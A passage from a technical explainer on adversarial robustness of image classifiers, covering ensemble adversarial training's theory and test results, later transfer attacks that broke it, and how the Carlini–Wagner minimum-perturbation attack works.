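*PubDef* also gives the best evidence that training on a few sources can protect against many others. Its CIFAR-10 model had 90.3% accuracy against the four attacks used in training and 88.6% against the strongest of 264 transfer attacks (24 source models, each combined with 11 attack algorithms). On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 63.0% in the same comparison. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred perturbations occupy relatively few directions, so that a model that resists some of them resists most.

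### The generalisation theorem

Tramèr and colleagues based their theoretical argument on domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from data with one distribution and then face data with another. Each attacker defines a distribution of images drawn from the data, perturbed by that attacker, and paired with their correct labels. The attackers used in training are A₁ to A_k, and the future attacker is A*. The training set has N examples, N/k from each training attacker, and H is the set of all classifiers that training could produce. For simplicity, the theorem leaves out clean images and perturbations computed on the model being trained.

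The theorem follows from a result that Zhang, Zhang and Ye (2013) proved in *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation*. With probability at least 1 − p over the choice of training examples, every classifier h in H satisfies

|R̂(h) − R*(h)| ≤ disc + 2·R_N(H) + O(√(ln(1/p)/N))

On the left, R̂(h) is the training risk, the average loss on the N training examples, and R*(h) is the expected loss on the future attacker's examples. The theorem requires a bounded loss, and cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it is simplest to count each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0. The left-hand side is then the gap between the error rate in training and the error rate under the new attack.

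The discrepancy, disc, measures how much the future attacker differs from the training attackers. It adapts a distance that Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) introduced in *Domain Adaptation*. For each training attacker Aᵢ, take any two classifiers h₁ and h₂ from H and compare how often they give the same answer:

discᵢ = max over h₁, h₂ of | Pr[h₁(x) = h₂(x) under Aᵢ] − Pr[h₁(x) = h₂(x) under A*] |

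The maximum comes from the pair of classifiers whose rate of agreement changes most between the two attackers, and disc is the average of discᵢ over all k training attackers.

R_N(H) is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily classifiers in H can fit random noise. Each training example is marked +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and the complexity reflects how closely the errors of the best-matching classifier in H follow those marks. A single fixed classifier would score close to zero on average. If H is flexible enough to produce any pattern of errors, some classifier in it can err on all the examples marked +1 and none of the others, which gives a complexity of about 1/2. For a fixed H of limited complexity, R_N(H) shrinks towards zero as N grows.

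The last term accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. Zhang and colleagues give an explicit formula for it, which equals √(ln(1/p)/(2N)) when the shares are equal and losses lie between 0 and 1. With p = 0.01 and 1.28 million independent examples, about the size of the ImageNet training set, the term is 0.0013.

### Putting numbers into the bound

Suppose that two classifiers in H agree on 90% of the examples from each training attacker but on only 50% of those from a new attacker. Each discᵢ is then at least 0.4, and so is their average. With unlimited data, the other two terms vanish, but the bound still allows a gap of 40 percentage points. A model with a 10% error rate in training could therefore have a 50% error rate under the new attack.

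Such a gap can occur. Suppose h₁ labels every example correctly, so that agreement with h₁ is the same as accuracy. The other classifier is then 90% accurate under the training attacks and 50% accurate under the new one, so its error rate rises by 40 points. The derivation requires H to contain the correct labelling rule, because Zhang and colleagues use that rule as one of the two classifiers when they relate their own measure of difference to the discrepancy.

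This makes the theorem nearly circular. If H contains the correct rule, the discrepancy is at least as large as the change in accuracy of any classifier in H, including the one that training produces. To show that the discrepancy is small, a defender would already have to know that no classifier in H does much worse under the new attack. It is not enough for old and new attacks to rank models' robustness similarly, although Tramèr and colleagues say that the discrepancy is small when they do. If two models' accuracies fall from 90% and 80% under the old attacks to 50% and 40% under the new one, their order stays the same but the discrepancy is at least 0.4.

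The discrepancy can be large even for the hold-out attackers in the experiments. When the model in training has the Inception v3 architecture, H includes the standard Inception v3, which has an error rate of 69.6% under its own perturbations and 43.8% under those from Inception v4. If Inception v3 is a training attacker and Inception v4 the future one, discᵢ is therefore at least 0.26, even though the future attacker is the weaker of the two against this network. With two frozen sources, the average discrepancy is at least 0.13, whatever the other source contributes. The bound is too loose to explain why the trained models did well against the hold-out models.

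The bound is also uninformative if the network can memorise arbitrary labels for its training set, as large image classifiers often can. Such a network can produce almost any pattern of errors on that set, so twice the complexity term is close to 1 and the bound allows any error rate, even when the attackers are identical.

### Why the theorem cannot cover a much stronger attacker

The informal version of the theorem bounds the error if the future attacker is not "much stronger" on average than those used in training. To see why this condition is needed, suppose that a model is 90% accurate against the training attackers, and that a new attacker with white-box access finds a successful perturbation for every image. The model agrees with the correct rule on 90% of the old examples and none of the new ones, so the discrepancy is at least 0.9, and the bound permits an error rate of 100%. More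 examples from the old attackers cannot help, because they contain no information about perturbations that only the new attacker finds. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence only down to the difference between the distributions, not to zero.

*PubDef* comes close to this case in practice. The CIFAR-10 model that kept 88.6% accuracy against the strongest transfer attack fell to 0% under white-box PGD with enough steps. Sitawarin and colleagues expected this and recommend the defence only where the owner can keep the weights secret.

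Tramèr and colleagues point out that the future attacker in the theorem does not have to respect the L∞ budget. However, the attacker's perturbations must not change the correct label. If a large perturbation turned a handwritten 3 into something people read as an 8, the old label would be wrong, and the bound would need the extra term that Zhang and colleagues derive for distributions with different labelling rules.

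*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls Zhang and colleagues' original bound "quite uninformative in practice", because its measure of difference depends on labels for the target data, which are usually missing. A defender against adversarial examples knows the labels but cannot sample from an attack that does not exist yet.

Later work has tried to use this kind of theory in training. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) derives a bound that depends on how much a model's internal features vary under attack, and adds a penalty on that variation to the training loss. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022) treats each attack algorithm as a separate domain and trains the model to perform similarly on all of them, on the reasoning that an attacker will switch to whichever attack the model handles worst.

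## How well has ensemble adversarial training held up?

The generalisation theorem is too loose to guarantee anything about new attackers, so the evidence for ensemble adversarial training comes from experiments. The defence performed well in the first ones, in 2017. Attackers then found ways to make stronger perturbations transfer, and by 2025 one attack fooled the best of the original models on more than 80% of images.

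### The ImageNet test

Tramèr and colleagues used 10,000 random ImageNet test images and an L∞ budget of 16/256. They computed perturbations on each of the three hold-out models, and on all three together. For each of these four sources, they ran five attacks: Step-LL, R+Step-LL, FGSM, an iterative FGSM that takes several small steps, and PGD with the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner. The last column of the table gives each model's highest error rate under any one of the 20 attacks.

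| Model and training | Clean images | White-box Step-LL | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, ordinary one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two frozen sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three frozen sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
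| Inception ResNet v2, two frozen sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 did best. Its worst error rate was 27.0%, only 7.4 points above the standard model's error rate on clean images. The defence lowered its clean accuracy by 0.6 points, compared with 1.6 to 2.2 points for Inception v3. The results look similar when a prediction counts as correct if the right class is among the model's five highest-scoring answers. By that measure, the worst error rate of Inception ResNet v2 fell from 17.8% to 11.7% with ordinary one-step training and to 7.9% with the ensemble method.

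"Worst" here means the single attack with the highest error rate over the whole test set. Counting every image on which any of the 20 attacks succeeded would give higher error rates.

The ranking of the attacks mattered a great deal later. FGSM transferred best. R+Step-LL and the iterative attacks caused fewer errors, although they are much stronger when the attacker has the model's weights. For example, when transferred from Inception v4 to the Inception v3 with ordinary one-step training, R+Step-LL produced an error rate of 31.4% and Step-LL 36.3%, even though R+Step-LL is the stronger white-box attack. Attacking all three hold-out models at once was no more effective than attacking them one at a time. Tramèr and colleagues got similar results with smaller budgets and with other hold-out models.

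### What the models could not resist

The ensemble-trained models had little protection against an attacker who knew their weights. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that white-box R+Step-LL and iterative Step-LL attacks caused about as many errors on these models as on the Inception v3 with ordinary one-step adversarial training, where two gradient steps were enough to produce a 58.3% error rate. They considered this acceptable for a model whose weights stay secret, since a black-box attacker can use such attacks only if the perturbations transfer from another model.

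Ensemble adversarial training reduced gradient masking but did not eliminate it. Inception v3 trained with two frozen source models made more errors under the worst transferred attack than under white-box Step-LL (34.0% against 30.0%), so the white-box attack was still failing to find some adversarial examples. But two gradient steps were now a stronger attack than a random step followed by a gradient step, as expected when the gradient at the original image is informative. On Inception ResNet v2, Step-LL reached 14% of an iterative attack's loss after ensemble training, up from 8% after ordinary one-step adversarial training and close to the standard model's 17%.

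Tramèr and colleagues also estimated how many different ways there are to fool each model near a given image. For each of 500 images, they looked for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that each caused an error. The standard Inception v3 had more than 50 such perturbations for 30% of the images. With ordinary one-step training and a budget of at least 10 brightness levels, the search found none for about 80% of the images, but 90 or more for most of the others. After ensemble adversarial training, only a small fraction of images had many such perturbations. But the search follows the model's gradient, so it can miss adversarial examples when a model masks its gradient, which probably explains much of the 80%.

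### Uneven gains on MNIST

On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues transferred 12 attacks with a budget of 0.3. Their average error rates, given in the previous section, showed clear gains for some networks and not for others. The error rates under the worst of the 12 attacks vary even more:

| Network | No frozen source | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: two convolutional layers | 10.8% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
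| B: three convolutional layers, input dropout | 8.9% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
| C: two convolutional layers, tanh units | 29.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% |
| D: fully connected layers | 32.5% | 38.6% | 29.8% |

Network C's worst error rate halved, while B's barely changed and D's fell by less than 3 points. B already had input dropout, which had largely prevented the degenerate solution, and D was close to linear. The method helped most where ordinary one-step training had failed badly, which fits the argument that its main benefit is decoupling. It was not a general remedy, since D still misclassified nearly a third of the digits under the worst attack.

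Ensemble-trained models did better against attacks in which a second network learns to generate the perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues had not tried this kind of attack, but they cite a 2018 experiment by Xiao and colleagues on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in which ensemble-trained models resisted such attacks and were often more robust than models trained on iterative attacks.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

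Defenders usually choose the attacks that test their own defence. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference in which independent teams wrote the attacks instead. Teams submitted programs that either altered ImageNet-like images or classified them, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. Attacks could not query the defences and had 500 seconds for each batch of 100 images. For each batch, the organisers picked the L∞ limit on the alterations at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks.

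The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the first development round, scoring 95.3% to the runner-up's 89.9%. The images were deliberately easy, and the model classified 97.9% of the unaltered ones correctly, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by less than 3 points on average.

Tramèr and colleagues then released the model's weights, which let other teams attack it directly or build on it. The final round used 5,000 secret images and drew 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones. The organisers also calculated each defence's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most, but did not count this towards the ranking.

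| Defence | Final rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned denoisers in front of four classifiers | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding, then the released model | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Random changes to the image, then the released model | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Released model alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The average doesn't show how easily a single good attack could break a defence, because it includes many weak attacks and a real attacker would pick the strongest. By accuracy under the worst attack, the entry in 24th place was the best in the competition, and the winner did poorly.

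The results only weakly support Tramèr and colleagues' point that defences incorporating ensemble adversarial training did better in the worst case. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), two of the winning entry's four classifiers were also ensemble-trained. The released model alone kept only 1.9% accuracy under its worst attack, so the 53.6% must have depended heavily on the random changes, which probably spoiled perturbations computed for the released model alone. Attackers had no chance to design an attack for the randomised version, so 53.6% probably overstates its robustness.

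### How attackers improved transfer

The competition's winning attack came from the same team as its winning defence. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, start from the observation that iterative attacks overfit. Each step increases the source model's loss as much as possible, and the attack can end up in a small region where only that model makes mistakes. Their remedy is momentum, which accumulates the gradients from earlier steps:

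gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The attack divides each gradient by its L1 norm so that every step has comparable influence, and μ controls how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step. Suppose μ is 1 and the gradient at one pixel is 0.5, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.1 over four steps, in arbitrary units. An ordinary iterative attack moves the pixel up, down, up and down, back to where it started. The accumulated values are 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, so the momentum attack moves it up every time and reaches the largest change allowed. Dong and colleagues found that momentum made successive steps more consistent in direction. They also mention a simpler possible explanation, that consistent steps produce perturbations with a larger L2 norm.

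They also attacked several source models at once by averaging their logits, since a perturbation that fools many models is more likely to fool another. In the test below, they held out one of the three ensemble-trained models and attacked the other two together with four standard models. They could change each pixel value by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255. All the models classified the 1,000 original images correctly, so the attack caused every error counted in the rates.

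| Held-out target | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, two frozen sources | 15.4% | 18.6% | 37.6% |
| Inception v3, three frozen sources | 15.0% | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two frozen sources | 6.4% | 9.9% | 23.3% |

Here the iterative attack transferred better than FGSM even without momentum, the opposite of what Tramèr and colleagues had found. But the attacker had an advantage, because two of the six source models had the same kind of training as the target. With a single standard source model, momentum attacks fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 at most 15.7% of the time.

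*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation cannot depend on the exact position of every pixel. Combined with momentum, this method fooled a set of six competition defences and baselines 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the competition's winning attack. The test used the winning attack's source models, which included all three ensemble-trained networks. Three of the six targets, including the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, were also source models, which raises both averages.

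*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) optimises the perturbation over many slightly shifted copies of the image, to make it less dependent on the particular regions the source model uses to recognise the object. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow, so the attack computes one gradient and blurs it with a fixed kernel, which has nearly the same effect. Combined with input diversity, the attack fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average, although all four source models were normally trained.

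*Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) changes how the gradient passes through the source model. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, z + f(z), and the path that carries z forward unchanged is called a skip connection. Each block therefore multiplies the gradient by 1 + f′ on the backward pass, where the 1 comes from the skip connection. The paper replaces this factor with 1 + γf′, with γ below 1. If f′ were 0.6 in each of three blocks, the path through skip connections alone would contribute 1/1.6³, or 24%, of the gradient, and setting γ to 0.5 would raise this to 1/1.3³, or 46%. The change raised the success rate of PGD perturbations computed on a DenseNet-201 against a standard Inception v3 from 36.0% to 65.5%, again with a budget of 16 brightness levels.

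In a note added to their paper in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported that Wu and colleagues' attack reduced the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet model to 22%. In the original test, the model's accuracy under the worst transferred attack was 73%. The two tests used different source models and perhaps different images, so the size of the drop is approximate. Tramèr and colleagues add that ensemble adversarial training still makes a model more robust to the new attacks.

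In the original test, Tramèr and colleagues assumed that multi-step perturbations transfer poorly, which was true of the multi-step attacks available in 2017. They could therefore treat the white-box weakness as a separate problem. Later attacks used momentum, input diversity, translation invariance and skip-connection gradients to make multi-step perturbations less specific to their source model, and the white-box weakness became a black-box one. In the terms of the generalisation theorem, the future attacker was much stronger than the attackers used in training.

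### Why multi-step training replaced it

The April 2020 note also states that adversarial training with multi-step attacks had superseded ensemble adversarial training. In 2017, attempts to scale multi-step training to ImageNet had failed, which was the main reason to settle for black-box robustness. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, succeeded by combining multi-step training with network layers that filter noise out of the model's internal features. Their model kept 55.7% accuracy under white-box PGD with 10 steps, compared with 27.9% for the best previous model. With 2,000 steps, their model kept 42.6%. Some of the improvement over the previous model came from the denoising layers rather than the training.

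If a model withstands white-box attacks, its robustness doesn't depend on how well attacks transfer from other models, because better source models and transfer techniques can only bring a black-box attacker closer to the white-box result. Xie and colleagues' model also won the competition in 2018, with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attackers, about 10 points ahead of the runner-up.

Tramèr and colleagues described multi-step training as the state-of-the-art defence against both white-box and black-box attacks that use a fixed type of perturbation. They mentioned one possible exception, the one-step training of Wong and colleagues, which avoids false robustness without extra source models. Given these alternatives, there is little reason to use the 2017 method, except perhaps where the weights are certain to stay secret and clean accuracy matters more than robustness.

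### The 2017 models as targets today

The three released models are still common targets for new transfer attacks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) adds a transformation of the image at several scales to existing attacks. Combined with input diversity and translation invariance, and using only the standard Inception v3 and v4 as sources, it had these success rates:

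| Target | Without the new transformation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, two frozen sources | 80.0% | 89.5% |
| Inception v3, three frozen sources | 78.5% | 90.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two frozen sources | 69.3% | 82.5% |

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) also attacks all three models and classes them as defences, alongside two undefended networks. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) attacks both Inception v3 models, but wrongly describes them as ensembles of three and four adversarially trained networks. Each is a single network, and the number in its usual name ("ens3" or "ens4") is the number of sources of training perturbations, including the network itself.

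The models are still useful for comparing attacks over time, because their weights have not changed since 2017. Differences between attacks are also still measurable on them, as the 13-point gain on Inception ResNet v2 shows, though success rates near 90% leave little room for further gains. The models are much less useful for judging whether an attack would work against a modern defence. They are well known to be weak against white-box attacks, and an attack that fools them may do little to a model trained on multi-step or well-tuned one-step perturbations.

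Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) provide a way to check this in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They ran more than 100 transfer attacks under the same conditions, and left the three ensemble-trained models out of the defences they tested. The table gives some of their results for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images, with the attacks computed on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. The denoiser is the method behind the winning defence of 2017, and the last column is a model trained with the method of Wong and colleagues. OPS averages gradients over random transformations and perturbations of the image, and DRA fine-tunes the source model before attacking it.

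| Attack | Standard Inception v3 | Denoiser | One-step training of Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 32.8% | 8.8% | 40.0% |
| Iterative FGSM | 17.7% | 5.9% | 39.7% |
| Momentum | 37.4% | 17.9% | 40.6% |
| Momentum and input diversity | 57.1% | 42.0% | 41.4% |
| Momentum and translation invariance | 38.9% | 25.4% | 41.7% |
| Skip-connection gradients | 45.9% | 25.3% | 41.3% |
| DRA | 95.0% | 93.2% | 70.8% |
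| OPS | 98.7% | 98.1% | 60.9% |

Better attacks raised the success rate against the denoiser from 5.9% to 98.1%, but the four techniques that broke the ensemble-trained models made almost no difference against the adversarially trained model. The rates in this benchmark count every misclassified image, including any that the model would get wrong without an attack. Such errors probably make up most of the 40% in the last column, since even the weakest attack scored 38.4% on the adversarially trained model.

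Targeted attacks avoid this problem, because a model rarely gives one particular wrong answer by chance. Even with 300 steps, almost all the targeted attacks succeeded against the adversarially trained model at most 0.3% of the time, but OPS succeeded 45.2% of the time. Adversarial training therefore held up far better than the denoiser against most transfer attacks, but not against the best.

Wang and colleagues also found that several newer attacks were weaker than older ones that the newer attacks' inventors had left out of their comparisons. They recommend testing on varied architectures and defences, and saving the altered images in a normal image format before testing, because rounding the pixel values can weaken an attack. A paper that reports only a high success rate on the three models from 2017 follows few of these recommendations.

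### Other defences with several sources

Like ensemble adversarial training, the denoiser learned from perturbations computed on other models, but it is a filter that removes perturbations and leaves the classifiers unchanged. Its training data came from 14 kinds of attack with a budget of 16 brightness levels, most of them iterative attacks on several models at once. The filter learned to make a classifier's internal features for the cleaned image match those for the original image. The 98.1% success rate of OPS shows that even training on many sources and multi-step attacks did not prepare the denoiser for later attacks.

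*PubDef*, described in the previous section, trains the classifier itself on multi-step perturbations from more varied sources than were used in 2017. Its own tests predate OPS, and the 2026 benchmark does not include it, so neither shows how well it would withstand the strongest current transfer attacks.

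## How does the Carlini–Wagner attack find a small perturbation?

The transfer attacks of the previous section work within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner instead built three white-box, targeted minimum-norm attacks, one each for the L2, L0 and L∞ norms. To find the closest adversarial example of any class, they target each wrong class in turn and keep the nearest result, which they call the best case. They consider this slower but more accurate than accepting any wrong class from the start.

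The L0 and L∞ attacks both build on the L2 attack. The L0 attack runs it repeatedly, and the L∞ attack replaces the L2 attack's distance term.

### Turning a condition into a penalty

For an image x and a target class t, the problem is:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = t, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

C(x + δ) is the class that the model outputs. Gradient descent cannot work with this condition directly, because a label has no slope. It stays "cat" while the pixels change, then switches to "dog" all at once. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the condition with a function f that is at most zero when the model outputs t and positive otherwise. They add f to the squared distance, with a weight c:

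minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term pulls the image back towards the original, and the second pushes it towards the target class. Szegedy and colleagues' search of 2013 had the same structure, with cross-entropy as the second term. Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f and settled on the margin loss:

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

Z stands for the logits, so the inner difference is the highest non-target logit minus the target's logit. In the earlier animal classifier, the logits for cat, dog and fox are 4, 2 and 1. If dog is the target, the highest other logit is cat's, and f is 2. If the attack moves the logits to 2.5, 3 and 1, the difference becomes −0.5. With κ = 0, f stops at zero, so increasing dog's lead no longer lowers f, and only the distance term still affects the search. With κ = 2, the attack keeps increasing dog's lead until it reaches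 2.

A tester who wants the smallest perturbation sets the confidence parameter, κ, to zero, while an attacker who needs adversarial examples to transfer to another model sets it higher. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. The share of adversarial examples that also fooled the other model rose roughly in proportion to κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20.

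### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.5, and after changes of δ₁ and δ₂ the rival class leads the target by 0.6 − 3δ₁ − δ₂. The first pixel has three times the influence of the second, so the smallest L2 perturbation that produces a tie changes it three times as much. That perturbation is (0.18, 0.06), because 3 × 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.6, and its length is about 0.19.

The penalised problem has the same solution if c is large enough. While the rival leads, the gradients of the distance term and the weighted margin loss cancel at δ = (1.5c, 0.5c), where the rival's lead is 0.6 − 5c.

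| Weight c | Best perturbation | Rival's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | (0.06, 0.02) | 0.4 |
| 0.08 | (0.12, 0.04) | 0.2 |
| 0.12 | (0.18, 0.06) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.18, 0.06) | 0 |

Once c reaches 0.12, raising it further doesn't change the solution, because f is flat beyond the boundary between the classes and a larger perturbation only adds distance. With κ = 0.4, the target class has to lead by 0.4, so the perturbation grows to (0.3, 0.1), and c has to be at least 0.2 to reach it.

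### Choosing the weight c

A needlessly large c does no harm in this example, but it does on a real network because of the path gradient descent takes. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, the first step in the example is (0.0036, 0.0012) if c is 0.12, but (0.3, 0.1) if c is 10, which is well past the boundary. The distance term would then pull the image back along the same line. If the boundary is curved, the early steps move the image in whichever direction lowers f fastest, and it may come back to a part of the boundary farther from the original image.

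Carlini and Wagner varied c between 0.01 and 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations than necessary. They chose the smallest c for which the attack succeeded. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best they could get with any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

No single value of c suits every image. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. The best c was often higher for adversarially trained models than for undefended ones.

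The attack therefore searches for c separately on each image. The published program (Carlini, 2016, *l2_attack.py*) starts at 0.001 and multiplies c by ten until the attack succeeds. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked, running nine rounds in total by default. In the two-pixel example, the attack would fail at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and succeed at 1. The remaining five rounds would try 0.55, 0.325, 0.213, 0.156 and 0.128, and all would succeed.

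Each round takes up to 10,000 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each variable to the recent history of its gradient. In Carlini and Wagner's trials, plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took much longer. The program keeps the smallest successful perturbation from any step of any round, so it does not matter if the last step lands on the wrong side of the boundary.

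Gradient descent can also get stuck in a local minimum, much as PGD can stop at a minor peak of the loss. The paper therefore recommends restarting it from several random points near the original image. Carlini's program does not use these restarts and always starts from the original image.

### Keeping the pixels valid

The simplest way to keep every pixel between 0 and 1 is projected gradient descent, which clips the pixels after each step. This can work poorly with optimisers that carry information over from earlier steps, such as Adam, because clipping changes the point from which the next step starts. Another method lets the pixels go out of range and clips them only when computing f. But if a pixel has drifted to 1.3, a small change to it makes no difference to the clipped image, so the gradient of f for that pixel is zero and doesn't move it back into range.

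The L2 attack uses a change of variable. It gives each pixel a new variable w, which may take any value, and sets

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel lies between 0 and 1. A pixel of 0.5 corresponds to w = 0, and raising it to 0.68, as in the two-pixel example, means moving w to 0.377. At w = 3 the pixel is 0.998, and larger values of w bring it closer to 1. A completely black or white pixel would require an infinite w, so the program shrinks the range of pixel values very slightly before it converts them to w.

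Image files use 256 brightness levels, but the search treats brightness as continuous and rounds at the end. Rounding can undo an attack that stops right at the boundary. In the two-pixel example, the solution (0.68, 0.56) corresponds to levels 173.4 and 142.8. Rounding these to 173 and 143 puts the rival ahead again by 0.004, and raising the first pixel to 174 puts the target back ahead. Carlini and Wagner repair their images in this way, using a greedy search over nearby brightness levels.

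### Seven objectives compared

To choose f, Carlini and Wagner tested seven objectives with all three methods of keeping pixels valid. They used 1,000 random cases, 20 rounds of search for c and 10,000 Adam steps per round. The ranking was the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the published MNIST figures, with the mean distance for a random target class followed by the success rate in brackets. The smoothed versions replace the sharp cut-off at zero with a gradual one.

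| Objective | Change of variable | Clipping inside f | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| Margin between probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| The same, smoothed | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| Target's shortfall from 50% probability | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
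| Margin between logits | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| The same, smoothed | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

Cross-entropy had the largest distances among the four objectives that always succeeded, and the paper's text calls it the worst objective, but the remaining three objectives often failed. Against the hardest target class, and with the change of variable, the margin between probabilities succeeded in only 18% of cases, while cross-entropy never failed. The low means in the first column are misleading because they leave out failures. For example, the 3.22 for the margin between probabilities is an average over only the easiest 44% or so of cases.

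The distances are probably squared, although the paper does not label them that way. With the margin loss, the mean distances for the easiest, random and hardest targets are 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03. Their square roots are 1.39, 1.86 and 2.46, close to the 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 that Carlini and Wagner report for the finished attack on MNIST. If the distances are squared, cross-entropy's perturbations were only about 12% longer than those of the margin loss.

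The method of keeping pixels valid mattered less. When f was the margin between logits, clipping inside f did about a fifth worse than either projection or a change of variable. Projection did slightly better than the change of variable, which the final attack uses.

### Why losses on probabilities fit badly

A fixed c works well only if the slope of f stays about the same between the original image and the boundary. Carlini and Wagner followed straight lines from 1,000 test images to their adversarial examples and found that the target's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The margin between logits therefore has a fairly steady slope, but the target's probability does not, because softmax makes it almost flat when the target's logit is far below the largest logit.

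Suppose only two classes matter and the rival leads the target by 14 logits. The target's probability is then about 0.0000008, and cutting the rival's lead by a small amount raises that probability by only 0.0000008 times the amount. At the boundary the factor is 0.25, about 300,000 times larger. An attack that tries to raise the probability therefore makes little progress at first unless c is huge, and near the boundary the same c makes the distance term irrelevant. Carlini and Wagner searched for c between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10¹⁰ with the target's shortfall from 50% probability as the objective, and the average c was a million.

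They give the same explanation for cross-entropy, but it does not fit the cross-entropy of the target class. The logarithm cancels the flattening, so this loss has a slope of almost exactly 1 even when the rival is 14 logits ahead. That would explain why the two logarithmic objectives always succeeded. It is harder to say why one did worse than the other, since both printed formulas contain errors. One would push the target's probability down, and the other takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.

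The explanation does fit the cross-entropy of the correct class, which an untargeted attack tries to raise. Rony and colleagues point out that a trained model is often almost certain of the right answer, so this loss starts close to zero and grows by several orders of magnitude during the search. It also has no upper limit, so it can dominate the distance term. The margin loss avoids both problems. Its untargeted form is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, again cut off at −κ.

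### Changing as few pixels as possible

Gradient descent cannot minimise the L0 norm directly. The number of changed pixels is the same whether a pixel moves by 0.001 or 0.5, so it has no useful slope. The L0 attack instead runs the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels:

1. Allow every pixel to change, and run the L2 attack.
2. Estimate each pixel's contribution by multiplying its change by the slope of f at that pixel.
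3. Reset the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Run the L2 attack on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution.
5. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and return the last success.

In the two-pixel example, the L2 attack returns (0.18, 0.06). Multiplying each change by its slope gives contributions of 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 and 1 × 0.06 = 0.06, so the attack freezes the second pixel. The first pixel can reach the boundary alone with a change of 0.2. Freezing the first pixel would have failed, because the second would have to rise by 0.6 and only has room for 0.5. When Carlini and Wagner ignored the slope and chose which pixels to freeze by the size of the change alone, the attack changed 1.5 times as many pixels.

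The search for c is cruder here, starting with a tiny value and doubling it after each failure. The published program (Carlini, 2016, *l0_attack.py*) also saves time by freezing several low-impact pixels per round, up to about six when 400 pixels have changed. It stops with an error if the model returns probabilities instead of logits, because probabilities would bring back the flat slopes described above.

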